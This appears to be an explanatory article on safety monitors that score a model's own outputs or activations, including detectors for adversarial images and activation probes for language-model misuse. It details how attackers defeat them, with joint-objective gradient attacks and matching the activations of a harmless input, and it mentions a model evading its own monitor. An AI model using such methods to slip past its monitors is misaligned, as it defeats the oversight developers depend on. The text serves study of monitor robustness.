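# Evasion of Monitors Built from a Model's Own Internal or Output Statistics

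## What are these monitors, and what counts as evading one?

A safety monitor is a rule that computes a score for each input to a machine-learning model and flags the input if the score passes a threshold. Many monitors compute the score from numbers that the model already produces, such as its confidence in an answer, how much that answer changes when someone adds noise to the input, or the pattern of values in its inner layers. Researchers built early monitors of this kind to catch images altered to fool a classifier. Developers of large language models now use similar monitors to catch requests for help with cyberattacks or weapons. An attacker who can compute the same numbers can also try to steer them, and researchers have argued since at least 2017 over how much protection then remains.

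### Classifiers, activations and gradients

A classifier assigns an input, such as an image, to one of a fixed list of classes. A neural network does this in layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by learned weights, adds an offset, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the result on. The numbers inside the layers are called activations. The last layer produces one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function converts logits to probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. If the logits for "cat", "dog" and "truck" are 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1, the probabilities are about 66%, 24% and 10%, and the classifier's answer is "cat".

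Language models have the same parts. Text enters as tokens (words or pieces of words), the network computes a list of activations for every token at every layer, and the final logits rank possible next tokens instead of classes. The lists are long. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) used 5,120 activations per token from a single layer of Beam, a language model made by their company, Reflection AI.

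An attacker can use gradients to work out how to change an image. For any number that a network computes from the image, such as the logit for "dog", the gradient has one entry per pixel, giving the rate at which the number rises as that pixel's value increases. A small change to the image raises the number fastest in the direction of the gradient and lowers it fastest in the opposite direction. Anyone who has the network's weights can compute the whole gradient with little more computation than it takes to run the network a few times.

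An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a model err. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) uses C(x) for the class that the network assigns to x. A targeted adversarial example is an image x′ close to a natural image x for which C(x′) = t, where t is a wrong class the attacker chooses. The perturbation budget is the largest change the attacker may make. In *Are Odds Really Odd?* (2019), Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran allowed each pixel to change by at most 8/255, about 3% of its range. Their search took 50 steps. Each step moved every pixel up or down according to the sign of the gradient, then brought any pixel that had left the budget back within it. The result looks like the original picture to a human.

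### A score and a threshold

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) defines its monitor as a function that equals 1 when a score exceeds a threshold τ and 0 otherwise. Designing a monitor therefore means choosing what score to compute and where to set τ. The choice of τ trades false positives against false negatives.

Suppose a monitor scores ten harmless inputs at 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.11, 0.15, 0.22, 0.28, 0.41, 0.58 and 0.73, and five attacks at 0.35, 0.62, 0.78, 0.88 and 0.95. The true positive rate is the share of attacks that score above a chosen threshold, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that score above it.

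| Threshold | Attacks flagged | True positive rate | Harmless inputs flagged | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2 of 5 | 40% | 0 of 10 | 0% |
| 0.6 | 4 of 5 | 80% | 1 of 10 | 10% |
| 0.3 | 5 of 5 | 100% | 3 of 10 | 30% |

No threshold separates the two groups completely, because their scores overlap. Accuracy alone would hide this, because a rule that never flagged anything would still classify ten of these fifteen inputs correctly. Carlini and Wagner therefore ask researchers to report both the true positive rate and the false positive rate, and at minimum the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%.

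Reducing false alarms can mean missing many more harmful passages. Alfano and colleagues split recorded sessions with AI agents into passages and set their monitor's threshold to flag at most 1% or at most 5% of the harmless sessions in a validation set. On new data, the monitor caught 65.0% of harmful passages at the 1% setting and 93.1% at the 5% setting. Developers still favor low false positive rates because nearly all traffic is harmless. At a 1% false positive rate, a million harmless conversations produce 10,000 false alarms. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report that their system at Anthropic flagged 0.05% of production traffic, which would be 500 conversations in a million.

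A false positive rate also depends on both the threshold and the traffic. At the same loose threshold, the monitor that Alfano and colleagues built flagged 0.56% of the harmless sessions in a collection of ordinary coding work, but about 19% (with a wide margin of error) of the harmless sessions from a red-teaming company, whose material is much closer to real attacks.

### Four families of monitor

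What a monitor reads is the most useful way to sort it.

**Output confidence or likelihood.** The simplest score is the probability the model gives its own answer. If a classifier gives its top class only 40%, the input may be suspicious. For text, the counterpart is likelihood, which is computed from the probability a language model assigns to each token given the tokens before it. Perplexity summarizes these probabilities in one number. A perplexity of 20 corresponds to a typical probability of 1 in 20 per token. A perplexity filter flags text with an unusually high value, such as gibberish. Carlini and Wagner remark in passing that an adversary can easily control a network's reported confidence.

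**Change of output under perturbation.** These monitors compute the output more than once and score the difference. A noise-response detector adds random noise to the input, while feature squeezing uses a simplified copy, such as an image with fewer colours. Another method keeps the input unchanged but switches off random parts of the network, then measures how much the answers vary over about 30 runs. The common reasoning is that a small disturbance should not change the label of a natural image, but an altered image's wrong label may depend on a precise arrangement of pixels that the disturbance disrupts.

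**Typicality of the activations.** These monitors score how typical the network's activations are. Kernel density estimation, for example, compares an input's activations in the last hidden layer with those of training images in the same class. If the input's activations are far from all of them, the estimated density is low and the monitor flags the input. Designing such a score requires harmless data but no examples of attacks.

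An activation probe is a small classifier trained on labelled examples to detect a property, such as harmful intent, from a model's activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the products and converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1. An early version, from image research, attached a detection network to the inner layers of a classifier. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) describes probes as a standard tool for monitoring language models in real time.

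These categories overlap. Hosseini and colleagues trained a small neural network on the logits of an image and of its noisy copies. Like a probe, the network is a trained classifier, but it relies on how noise changes the model's output, so it belongs with the noise-response detectors.

### Why developers use them

The main alternative is to have a second language model judge the text, which works well but is expensive. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues put the extra inference cost at about 25% when Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller Anthropic model, screens the traffic of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Kramár and colleagues note that a monitor as capable as the monitored model could double the total cost.

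A probe avoids most of this because the monitored model has already computed the activations to produce its answer, and only a small calculation remains. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that probes performed comparably to Gemini models prompted to act as classifiers, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Alfano and colleagues measured a 0.6% loss of output speed with 64 simultaneous users when their probe ran on an additional graphics processor, and 4.8% when it shared one with the model. Slowdowns this small make it feasible to score every token, and so to interrupt a harmful answer partway through.

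Developers often use a monitor that needs little compute to screen exchanges before a more compute-intensive one. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, by Cunningham and colleagues, describes a system in which a linear probe screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. The full system uses a fortieth of the compute of their baseline. In OpenAI's internal monitoring system, described in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), activation probes are "Layer 0" and a model-based reviewer is the next layer. The findings at Google DeepMind informed probes that now run on the public versions of Gemini.

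The other attraction of these monitors is that they can need little data. A threshold on confidence or perplexity can be set with only a sample of harmless inputs. For probes, Wu and Wei varied the number of labelled examples and the size of the model. On the task of telling true statements from false ones, a model with 72 billion parameters needed about 240 labels to get halfway from chance to its best achievable result, while a model with half a billion needed 8,200. At that halfway point, by their fitted curve, a probe would rank a random false statement above a random true one only about 72% of the time. Alfano and colleagues trained on roughly a million labelled passages and were still seeing gains at the end. A few hundred labels are enough for a first version of a probe, but a good one for a difficult subject can take far more.

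### Evasion means meeting two conditions at once

An attacker evades a monitor when the input achieves the attacker's aim and the score stays on the harmless side of the threshold. For an image classifier with a monitor whose score s rises with suspicion, the attacker needs an x′ within the perturbation budget such that

C(x′) = t and s(x′) ≤ τ.

For a language model, the first condition becomes that the model actually gives the harmful help.

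An evasion succeeds only if the input both fools the classifier and passes the monitor. An untouched photograph, for example, passes the monitor but doesn't fool the classifier. A monitor adds protection to the extent that the changes that lower its score also undo the attack or push the alteration beyond the budget. If an input can meet both conditions with little extra effort, the monitor adds almost no protection, however well it performed before anyone tried to evade it.

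The attacker here is a person, or a program working for one, who chooses the input. A model that tries to evade its own monitor is a separate problem, which Alfano and colleagues leave open.

### What the attacker knows

Whether an attacker can meet both conditions depends heavily on what the attacker knows about the monitor. Carlini and Wagner distinguish three levels:

- A *zero-knowledge* attacker does not know that a monitor exists and simply attacks the unprotected model.
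- A *limited-knowledge* attacker knows the type of monitor and how its makers trained it, but has neither the trained monitor nor the exact training data.
- A *perfect-knowledge* attacker has everything, including the monitor's parameters, and can therefore compute gradients of its score.

A zero-knowledge attack is a fixed attack, meaning that it is designed without regard to the monitor. The other two levels describe an informed attacker, which the research literature calls "adaptive". To imitate limited knowledge in an experiment, Carlini and Wagner split the training data in half, trained one monitor on each half, attacked the first with full access and checked whether the resulting images also got past the second. Adversarial examples often carry over between separately trained networks, which is called transferability.

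Kerckhoffs's principle, a computer security rule that dates from nineteenth-century cryptography, holds that a system should stay secure when its design becomes public. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, put it as "The enemy knows the system". Hosseini and colleagues apply the principle to monitors, saying that a defender must assume that even an attacker with no access to the trained model fully knows how the monitor works.

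In cryptography, the principle leaves only the key secret. Read strictly, it requires a monitor to withstand the limited-knowledge attacker, with the trained parameters serving as the key. The perfect-knowledge test gives the attacker those parameters too. This is realistic for a model whose weights anyone can download. For a commercial model whose interface shows users only text, it is a deliberately harsh assumption, and how much importance to give it is disputed. Keeping the parameters secret also offers little protection if attacks developed on a home-made copy work on the original.

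### The average attack and the worst one

A monitor's true positive rate is the share of attacks in a test set that score above its threshold. It predicts how well the monitor will detect future attacks to the extent that they resemble those in the set. That similarity is a fair assumption for careless misuse or for attackers reusing published tricks.

Worst-case detection depends on the lowest score among all the inputs that stay within the attacker's limits and achieve the attacker's aim. The monitor passes only if even that score exceeds the threshold. In the invented example above, a threshold of 0.6 catches 80% of the attacks on average, but an attacker who finds the one that scores 0.35 can send it repeatedly, and the monitor will miss it every time.

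The gap appears in measurements even before attackers adapt to the monitor. Alfano and colleagues replayed recorded attacks on Beam and found that the share of attempts that succeeded without being flagged fell from 8.27% to 0.56% with their probe running. But at least one successful attack still went unflagged for 16 of 88 types of harmful behaviour, down from 77. The program that produced the attacks had received no feedback from the probe, so these results cover only attacks that were not adapted to it. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues give the same caveat for their low-compute classifiers, since their red-teamers (people paid or assigned to test a system by attacking it) knew nothing about the detectors. Kramár and colleagues, whose probes are in service, write that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

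Nobody can check every possible input to a large model, so researchers estimate the worst case by searching for it as hard as they can. In the tests of *Constitutional Classifiers++*, red-teamers spent more than 1,700 hours in all, and none found an attack that got the final system to answer all eight test questions in as much detail as an undefended model would. This is better evidence about the worst case than any score on a fixed test set, but it is limited to what those people could find with the access and time they had.

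## Why did noise-response and squeezing detectors look reliable?

Between 2017 and 2019, researchers built detectors that caught more than 95% of attacks on image models in their best tests, with few false alarms. Most of these detectors disturb the image or the network and measure how much the output changes. The reported rates were accurate for the attacks tested, but most of those attacks were not designed to evade the detector.

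The tests used three standard image collections. MNIST contains small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats and trucks. ImageNet contains larger photographs in 1,000 classes and is the closest to realistic use.

### The log-odds test

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, proposed a noise-response detector that tracks the difference between two classes' logits. Suppose a network assigns an image x to class y. Write f_y(x) for the logit of that class and f_z(x) for the logit of some other class z. The defender doesn't know the true class, so the following steps have to cover every z other than y:

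1. Compute the gap between the two logits, f_z(x) − f_y(x). The gap is negative, because y has the highest logit.
2. Add random noise η to the image many times, compute the gap each time and average the change:
   shift = average over η of { [f_z(x + η) − f_y(x + η)] − [f_z(x) − f_y(x)] }
3. Standardise the shift:
   score = (shift − μ) / σ
   Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the same change on clean images of class y.
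4. Compare the score with a threshold τ for that pair of classes. Flag the image if the score reaches the threshold for any z.

The gap is also the logarithm of the ratio between the two classes' probabilities, which gives the test its name.

Suppose an attacker has altered a picture of a cat so that the network labels it "dog". The logit is 8 for "dog" and 5 for "cat", so the gap (cat minus dog) is −3. Averaged over many noisy copies, the logits are 6 for "dog" and 6.5 for "cat", so the gap rises by 3.5 to 0.5. If the average rise for this pair of labels is 0.4 in unaltered images, with a standard deviation of 0.8, the score is (3.5 − 0.4) / 0.8, or about 3.9. With a threshold of 2.5, the detector flags the image. For an unaltered picture of a dog, the gap might rise only from −3 to −2.5, which gives a score of about 0.1.

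In this example, noise restores the correct label, but the test can flag the input even when it doesn't. If the noisy averages were 7 for "dog" and 6.5 for "cat", the label would stay wrong and the score would still be about 2.6, just above the threshold. In the experiments by Roth and colleagues, noise raised the probability of the true class faster than any other class's, but generally not enough to make it the top answer. Adding noise and reading the new label would therefore have missed most of what the test detects.

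The mean, standard deviation and threshold differ between pairs because some classes are easier to confuse than others. Noise may push a natural cat picture some way toward "dog" but hardly at all toward "truck", so a shift that is normal toward "dog" can be suspicious toward "truck". Ten classes give 90 ordered pairs to calibrate.

The scores can also be used to guess the true class, by choosing the class z whose score exceeds its threshold by the most. Roth and colleagues improved on this guess with a small classifier trained on the scores. On attacked CIFAR-10 images, this classifier raised the accuracy of their best network from 2.6% to 92.7%.

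### Why noise should pull an altered image back

Developers train classifiers to give stable answers, often by adding noise to the training images, so noise should barely change the gap between the logits for a natural image. Roth and colleagues argue that common attacks find changes that overfit to the exact pixels of one image, so adding noise weakens their effect and the logits move back toward the true class.

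They expected a drift toward the true class, rather than some other class, because an altered image stays very close to its original. For one standard attack on CIFAR-10, the altered image's distance to its original averaged 7.5% of its distance to the nearest other image in the dataset.

Roth and colleagues call the region around such an image an "adversarial cone". They looked for it by plotting the average probability of the true class over flat slices through the space of possible images. One axis of each slice ran from the natural image to the altered one, and the other ran in a random direction at right angles to the first. The wrong class occupied a narrow cone along the direction of the attack, with the true class on either side. Random noise in an image with thousands of pixel values moves the image almost entirely at right angles to that direction, so it tends to carry the image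 out of the cone.

Altered images were an average of 0.37 from the nearest decision boundary, the border in image space where the network's label changes, compared with 0.27 for natural images. This rules out the simpler explanation that altered images just lie closer to a boundary.

Roth and colleagues proved only part of this account. Their three propositions concern the activations in the last hidden layer, which the network multiplies by a set of weights for each class to produce the logits:

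- If an attacker could set these activations directly, the most efficient change would follow the difference between the weights of the target class and those of the true class.
- Any change in activations that switches the label from the true class to another has no component pointing against that direction.
- Under a mild condition, a small enough change to the pixels, computed from gradients, brings the activations closer to any target the attacker has chosen.

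These propositions describe how gradient attacks work, but they don't predict how noise will affect the altered images. The fragility of the attacks and the existence of the cones are conjectures supported by experiments, and the fragility conjecture covers only "common" attacks. If another attack could find an altered image that is stable under noise, the detector would fail even though the propositions still held.

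### What the log-odds test caught

In the main experiments, the attacker took 20 gradient steps within a perturbation budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 2/255 on ImageNet. Roth and colleagues reported 99% detection at about 1% false positives on both datasets. On ImageNet, true positive rates ranged from 99.6% to 99.9% across the five networks tested, and false positive rates ranged from 0.3% to 1.9%. On CIFAR-10, detection reached 99% only for the most accurate of the three networks.

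The detection rate on CIFAR-10 stayed nearly constant when the attacker took from 10 to 1,000 steps. It fell to 91.6%, at 4.8% false positives, against an attack by Carlini and Wagner that searches for the smallest change that produces the wrong label. The test is therefore unlikely to have worked only because of one attack setting.

Unlike most earlier authors, Roth and colleagues also tested against an informed attacker. They computed each change to fool the network on average across 100 noisy copies of the image, which should make the change less fragile. For this experiment they loosened the thresholds, aiming for a false positive rate below 5% instead of below 1%.

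| CIFAR-10 network | Fixed attack: false positive rate | Fixed attack: true positive rate | Informed attack: false positive rate | Informed attack: true positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet | 0.2% | 99.1% | 4.5% | 71.4% |
| 7-layer network | 0.8% | 95.0% | 2.8% | 75.5% |
| 4-layer network | 1.4% | 93.8% | 4.1% | 81.3% |

Even with the looser thresholds, the detector missed between 19% and 29% of the altered images. The network with the best result against the fixed attack had the worst against the informed one. An attacker with a handful of images to choose from could expect at least one to go undetected, so these results don't support Roth and colleagues' claim that an adversary aware of the defence "cannot evade our detector".

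The experiment was also a limited search for the worst case. The researchers tried other versions of the attack, including one that followed gradients through the statistical test itself, and kept the version that worked best. But a high detection rate can result from either a strong detector or a poor search, and we can't tell which from one group's attempts.

### Feature squeezing

In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) simplified the image instead of adding noise. They reasoned that image formats store far more detail than a classifier needs, which gives attackers room for their changes. Removing the extra detail should therefore undo an attack without changing the label of a natural image.

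One branch of their detector reduces the colour depth. A greyscale pixel normally takes one of 256 values, and the most severe version of this filter leaves only black and white. If an attacker lightens a pixel from 0.1 to 0.4 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the filter still turns it black. The other branch smooths the image by replacing each pixel with the median of a small window around it. If an attacker turns a single pixel white in a dark area, the median is still dark.

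The two branches cover different attacks. Reducing the colour depth removes small changes spread over many pixels, but a change from black to white survives it. Smoothing removes large changes to a few isolated pixels.

For each simplified copy, the score adds up the differences in probability over all classes:

score = Σ |p_i(original) − p_i(simplified)|

Here p_i is the probability of class i. The score is 0 if the two outputs are identical and 2 if the network is completely certain of a different class each time. If simplifying an image changes the output from 90% "cat" and 10% "dog" to 20% "cat" and 80% "dog", the score is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4. The combined detector uses the highest score from any branch because the defender doesn't know which kind of attack to expect.

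Early tests showed high accuracy. Xu and colleagues found that the black-and-white filter alone was 99.74% accurate on MNIST digits altered by the fast gradient sign method, an attack that moves every pixel once by the same amount. When they added a second attack, which changes only a few pixels, the combined detector reached 98.73%. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) instead credits the combined detector with 99.74% accuracy on fixed attacks.

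A later version of their paper tested up to eleven attacks on each dataset. The combined detector caught 98% of successful attacks on MNIST, 85% on CIFAR-10 and 86% on ImageNet, with false positive rates of about 4%, 5% and 8%.

Two assumptions explain much of this pattern. The first is that simplifying a natural image barely changes the model's prediction. MNIST digits are already nearly black and white, so a threshold of 0.0005 kept false positives from the black-and-white filter below 5%. The equivalent filter damaged CIFAR-10 photographs so badly that the threshold had to rise to 1.9997, almost the maximum possible score, and the filter then caught about 1% of attacks. Colour photographs need gentler filters, which also give an attacker more freedom to alter the image.

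The other assumption is that the attacker's changes are small or sparse enough for the filter to remove. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) tested smoothing alone in a follow-up paper, *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples*, against the attacks that Carlini and Wagner had designed to change an image as little as possible. Accuracy was 98.8% on MNIST and 87.5% on CIFAR-10, where the false positive rate was 20%. Xu and colleagues observed that the small size of the changes, which made these attacks impressive, also helped make them easy to undo.

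Cruder attacks were harder to detect. On CIFAR-10, the combined detector caught 100% of the examples from some Carlini and Wagner attacks but only 21% of those from the fast gradient sign method, one of the oldest attacks tested. Xu and colleagues suspected that the older attack escaped because it made larger changes to the images. An attacker might therefore get past the detector without studying it. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) later reported success using standard attacks at stronger settings.

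The follow-up explicitly excluded attackers who adapt to feature squeezing, though it described adapting as likely to be difficult. The later version of the main paper included an informed attack, borrowed from He and colleagues, but only on MNIST. Without a limit on the changes, 68% of attempts to produce any wrong label succeeded. When Xu and colleagues clipped the changes to 0.3 per pixel, success fell to 1%. This looked reassuring, although a search designed for that limit might have found more successful attacks.

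### Dropout uncertainty

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, disturbed the network instead of the image. They used dropout, a training technique that switches off a random selection of the network's hidden units at each step so that the network doesn't depend too heavily on any of them. Developers normally turn dropout off after training. Feinman and colleagues left it on, ran each image through the network T = 50 times and measured how much the answers varied:

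U(x) = (1/T) Σ (ŷ_i · ŷ_i) − (ȳ · ȳ)

ŷ_i is the list of class probabilities from run i, and ȳ is the average of these lists over all runs. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. Suppose there are two runs and two classes. If both runs give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, then U = 0.82 − 0.82 = 0. If one run gives 0.9 and 0.1 and the other gives 0.5 and 0.5, then U = 0.66 − 0.58 = 0.08. A high U means the answer depends on which parts of the network happen to be active.

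Feinman and colleagues expected high values on altered images for a geometric reason. Very few of the possible arrangements of pixels look like photographs, and researchers often picture those that do as a thin curved surface, or manifold, in the space of all arrangements. Gradually turning a picture of a cat into one of a dog would mean moving along this surface. An adversarial change switches the label without meaningfully changing the content, so Feinman and colleagues assumed that it pushes the image off the surface. The network had no training data there, so its random sub-networks should disagree more.

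The detector combined this score with a kernel density estimate, which is low for images with unusual activations. It ranked a random attack above a random harmless image 93% of the time on MNIST, 86% on CIFAR-10 and 90% on a collection of house-number photographs. As a control, the harmless images included some with random noise about as large as the attacks, so the results showed that the detector was responding to more than the size of the change.

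One result already pointed to a weakness in the uncertainty score, which measures how much the network's answers vary. Feinman and colleagues ran a repeated-step attack in two versions, one that stopped as soon as the label changed and one that continued well past that point. On CIFAR-10, the version that stopped early raised uncertainty for 83% of images, but the version that continued raised it for only 4%, even though it used no information about the detector.

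The density estimate compensated for this, since it decreased on 99% of the same images. Combining two scores that fail on different attacks helps only if a single attack can't evade both. Feinman and colleagues didn't test an attack designed to evade both.

### Requiring stability and closeness to a boundary

The attack that kept going suggests that an attacker can evade any stability test by pushing the image so far into the wrong class that a small disturbance can't bring it back. *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (Yu, Hu and colleagues, 2019) presents a detector designed to catch such images.

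These detectors rely on two properties of natural images that seem to conflict. Random noise rarely changes an image's label, but an attacker who follows the gradient can change it within a few steps, because almost every image in such a high-dimensional space lies close to a decision boundary. Both can be true if few directions lead to a nearby boundary, since random noise would almost never move the image in one of those directions, but following the gradient would.

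The detector measures each property with a score and flags an image if either score is too high. The first score is the total change in class probabilities after adding noise. The second is the number of gradient steps needed to change the label, which the detector finds by attacking the image. An altered image that is barely inside the wrong class should fail the noise test, while one deep inside that class should take too many steps to move out of it.

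Yu and colleagues first tested this on 1,000 ImageNet images with an attack designed to make images stable under noise, but not to keep them close to a decision boundary. After about 100 attack steps, the altered images were as stable as natural ones, so the noise test alone could no longer tell them apart. From about the same point, the number of steps needed to move the altered images to a boundary began to rise. After 400 attack steps, the typical ranges of this step count for natural and altered images hardly overlapped.

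They then gave the attacker an objective that covered both requirements. The results again suggested a trade-off. In one run with a small step size, at a false positive rate of 20%, the noise test caught 59% of altered images and the test of closeness to a chosen class caught 21%. When the same attack took steps ten times as large, at the same false positive rate, the noise test caught 7% and the closeness test caught 72%.

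Yu and colleagues reported that their detector caught 97.6% of attacks at a 5% false-positive rate when the attackers didn't know about it. Against their own informed attacker, its worst result was 49% detection at a 20% false-positive rate. That is better than the 20% that random flagging would catch, but the detector still missed about half the attacks. The earlier feature-squeezing method did worse and caught almost none of the attacks that Yu and colleagues adapted to it. Their informed attacker could change each pixel by up to 10% of its range, a generous limit that often left visible distortion.

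The detector assumes that natural images tolerate noise and lie close to a decision boundary, which is less true of CIFAR-10 than of ImageNet. CIFAR-10 images have fewer pixels and so tend to lie farther from a boundary, and the network that Yu and colleagues trained on them tolerated only a tenth as much noise as their ImageNet network. They recommended using the detector only where both assumptions hold. It was also slow, taking about five seconds per natural image.

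The central claim is that meeting one requirement makes the other harder to meet. The experiments show this for the attacks tested, but they don't rule out an altered image that meets both. Natural images meet both, so the requirements are compatible in principle.

### Attacks that had no reason to pass

A fixed attack usually aims to produce a wrong label while keeping the change small. Some attacks stop as soon as the label changes, and others search for the smallest change that works. Both leave the image near the edge of the wrong class, where noise, smoothing or dropout can easily affect the result. The main attack used by Roth and colleagues went further past the boundary, but its objective still did not reward stability under noise. The high detection rates therefore reflected where these attacks happened to stop, and the attacker had no reason to stop anywhere else.

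When Feinman and Xu published their first results, researchers normally tested only against such attacks. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) estimates that the share of defences tested against informed attackers rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Roth and Yu's detectors come from the later period, and both teams tried to defeat their own detectors. Tramèr and colleagues found that such tests were typically incomplete, often because researchers reused an attack built for an earlier defence. Tramèr's team later got past both detectors.

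## Why can a detection score become part of an attacker's objective?

An attacker who knows about a detector can add its score to the quantity that the attack minimises. The search then looks for an image that both fools the classifier and passes the detector. The argument that this defeats a monitor has four premises:

1. The monitor computes its score from the input, perhaps with the help of some random numbers.
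2. The attacker can work out how the score changes as the input changes.
3. At least one input within the perturbation budget achieves the attacker's aim and scores no higher than the threshold.
4. A search guided by this information finds such an input at a cost the attacker can afford.

Any monitor that uses a model's own statistics computes its score from the input, and an attacker with full access can usually calculate the gradient of that score. The attacker can then use the gradient to search for an input that evades the monitor. Whether such an input exists, and whether the search will find it, depends on the particular model, monitor and budget.

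### One objective for two requirements

Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, describe the usual form of the joint objective. The attacker looks for the image x′ with the lowest value of

L(x′, t) + λ · s(x′)

while keeping every pixel within ε of its original value. L is the classifier loss, a number that falls as the network gets closer to answering with the attacker's chosen class t. The detector's score is s, which rises with suspicion. The weight λ sets the relative importance of the two terms, and ε is the perturbation budget.

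An attacker who adds the detector's score to the objective can search with the same kind of small steps as without a detector. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so each step needs only one more gradient calculation.

The attacker wants to meet two conditions, C(x′) = t and s(x′) ≤ τ, but gradient descent can only lower a single number. Without a detector, this isn't a problem, because the attacker can lower the classifier loss and enforce the budget exactly by clipping pixels to the permitted range. Clipping can't enforce s(x′) ≤ τ, because the detection score is a complicated function of the image. The attacker therefore adds a detection term to the classifier loss, using λ to set their relative weight, and lowers the sum. The image with the lowest sum may not meet both conditions.

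Carlini and Wagner also used a different construction, which merges the classifier and the detector into one function with an extra class for flagged images. The ordinary classes keep their logits. The extra class gets the logit

(D(x) + 1) × (the largest ordinary logit)

where D(x) is positive if the detector flags the image and negative if it doesn't. Suppose the largest ordinary logit is 7, for "dog". If D(x) is 0.5, the extra class gets 10.5 and wins. If D(x) is −0.5, it gets 3.5 and the answer is still "dog". As long as the largest logit is positive, any image that makes the merged function answer "dog" has also passed the detector. A classifier with a detector attached is therefore still a classifier, and attackers can try their existing methods on it.

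### Adding a score is easy, but a solution may not exist

An attacker can easily add a differentiable detection score (one that has a gradient) to an objective. This would be true even of a perfect monitor that no input could evade, so we can't judge how much protection a monitor gives from the fact that its score can be added.

Whether the combined problem has a solution, and whether optimisation finds it, are empirical questions. An example with inputs of only two numbers shows how there can be no solution, or how optimisation can miss one that exists.

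The input starts at (−1, 0). The classifier uses only the sign of the first number, so it puts this input in the negative class. The attacker wants the positive class and may change each number by up to 1.5, so the first can range from −2.5 to 0.5 and the second from −1.5 to 1.5.

Suppose a detector's score is an input's first number minus its second, and the detector flags any input that scores above 0.2. An attacker who ignores the detector and raises the first number as far as possible reaches (0.5, 0), which scores 0.5 and is flagged. If the attacker also raises the second number to 0.4, the score falls to 0.1 and the input passes the detector. The input is still in the positive class because the classifier doesn't use the second number.

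A joint objective can find such a point automatically. Let the classifier loss be minus the first number, so that it falls as the first number rises. The attacker then minimises

−(first) + λ · (first − second)

The result depends on λ:

| λ | Where the search ends | Detector's score | Class | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | Positive | Detector flags the input |
| 0.5 | (0.5, 1.5) | −1 | Positive | Attack succeeds |
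| 2 | (−2.5, 1.5) | −4 | Negative | Input passes but doesn't fool the classifier |

With λ = 2, lowering the first number reduces the detector's term by more than it raises the classifier loss, so the search moves away from the positive class. An attacker who tried only that weight might conclude that the detector is secure.

If the detector instead flags any input whose first number is between −0.9 and 0.9, the original input passes, but the attacker can't raise its first number above 0.5. Every positive value within reach is flagged, so no search can succeed. If the budget rises to 2, the attacker can reach (1, 0), which is in the positive class and passes.

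Even with the larger budget, a search can miss this solution. Let the detector's score be 0.9 minus the absolute value of the first number, and let positive scores be flagged. With λ = 1.5, the joint objective is −1.15 at (1, 0), and no permitted input whose first number is below 1 achieves an objective that low. But at the starting point, decreasing the first number lowers the objective, so gradient descent decreases it until it reaches −3, where the objective is −0.15. With λ = 0.5, the same search increases the first number and finds the solution.

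### Matching a harmless input's activations

Instead of handling each score separately, an attacker can copy the activations of a harmless input. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, introduced this method for images. They took a source image and a "guide" image g of a different class, and looked for the image x′ with the lowest value of

‖φ_k(x′) − φ_k(g)‖²

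while keeping every pixel close to the source. φ_k(x) is the list of activations at layer k for image x. The expression subtracts one list from the other, squares the differences and adds them up.

In a simple network, each layer's activations depend only on those of the layer before. If two images have identical activations at layer k, they also have identical activations at every later layer, including the logits, so the network gives them the same label with the same confidence. A probe or kernel density estimate that reads any layer from k onward also gives them the same score. If the monitor accepts the guide image, it therefore accepts the altered one. Tramèr and colleagues recommend the method because matching the activations at one layer also matches any statistic computed from them.

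With activation matching, the attacker also doesn't have to choose λ, because the guide image already has both the class and the harmless score the attacker wants. The attacker needs access to the model but doesn't need to know which statistic the monitor computes, as long as the monitor reads only the matched layer or later ones.

Sabour and colleagues tested the method on 100 random pairs of ImageNet images, allowing each pixel to change by up to 10 of its 255 levels. The network never gave the altered image the source's class, and in 95 cases it gave the guide's class, although the objective didn't include classes. The altered images' activations were also typical of natural images, which is the property a monitor based on typical activations uses to recognise harmless inputs. In a late layer, 71% of altered images had the same three nearest neighbours among natural images as their guides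 did.

One of the argument's limits is that real matches are only approximate. A linear probe's scores for two images, before conversion to probabilities, can differ by at most the norm of the probe's weight vector times the distance between the images' activations. A close enough match therefore guarantees similar scores on that probe, but another probe trained on the remaining differences might still detect them.

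A match at one layer also leaves the earlier layers free to differ. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, found that activations before the matched layer generally differed from those of the reference image. A monitor that reads an early layer could use this difference. Sabour and colleagues also needed a larger budget to match layers close to the input. Some networks have connections that skip layers, so a match at one layer may not determine everything that follows. Feather and colleagues matched such networks only where all the branches meet.

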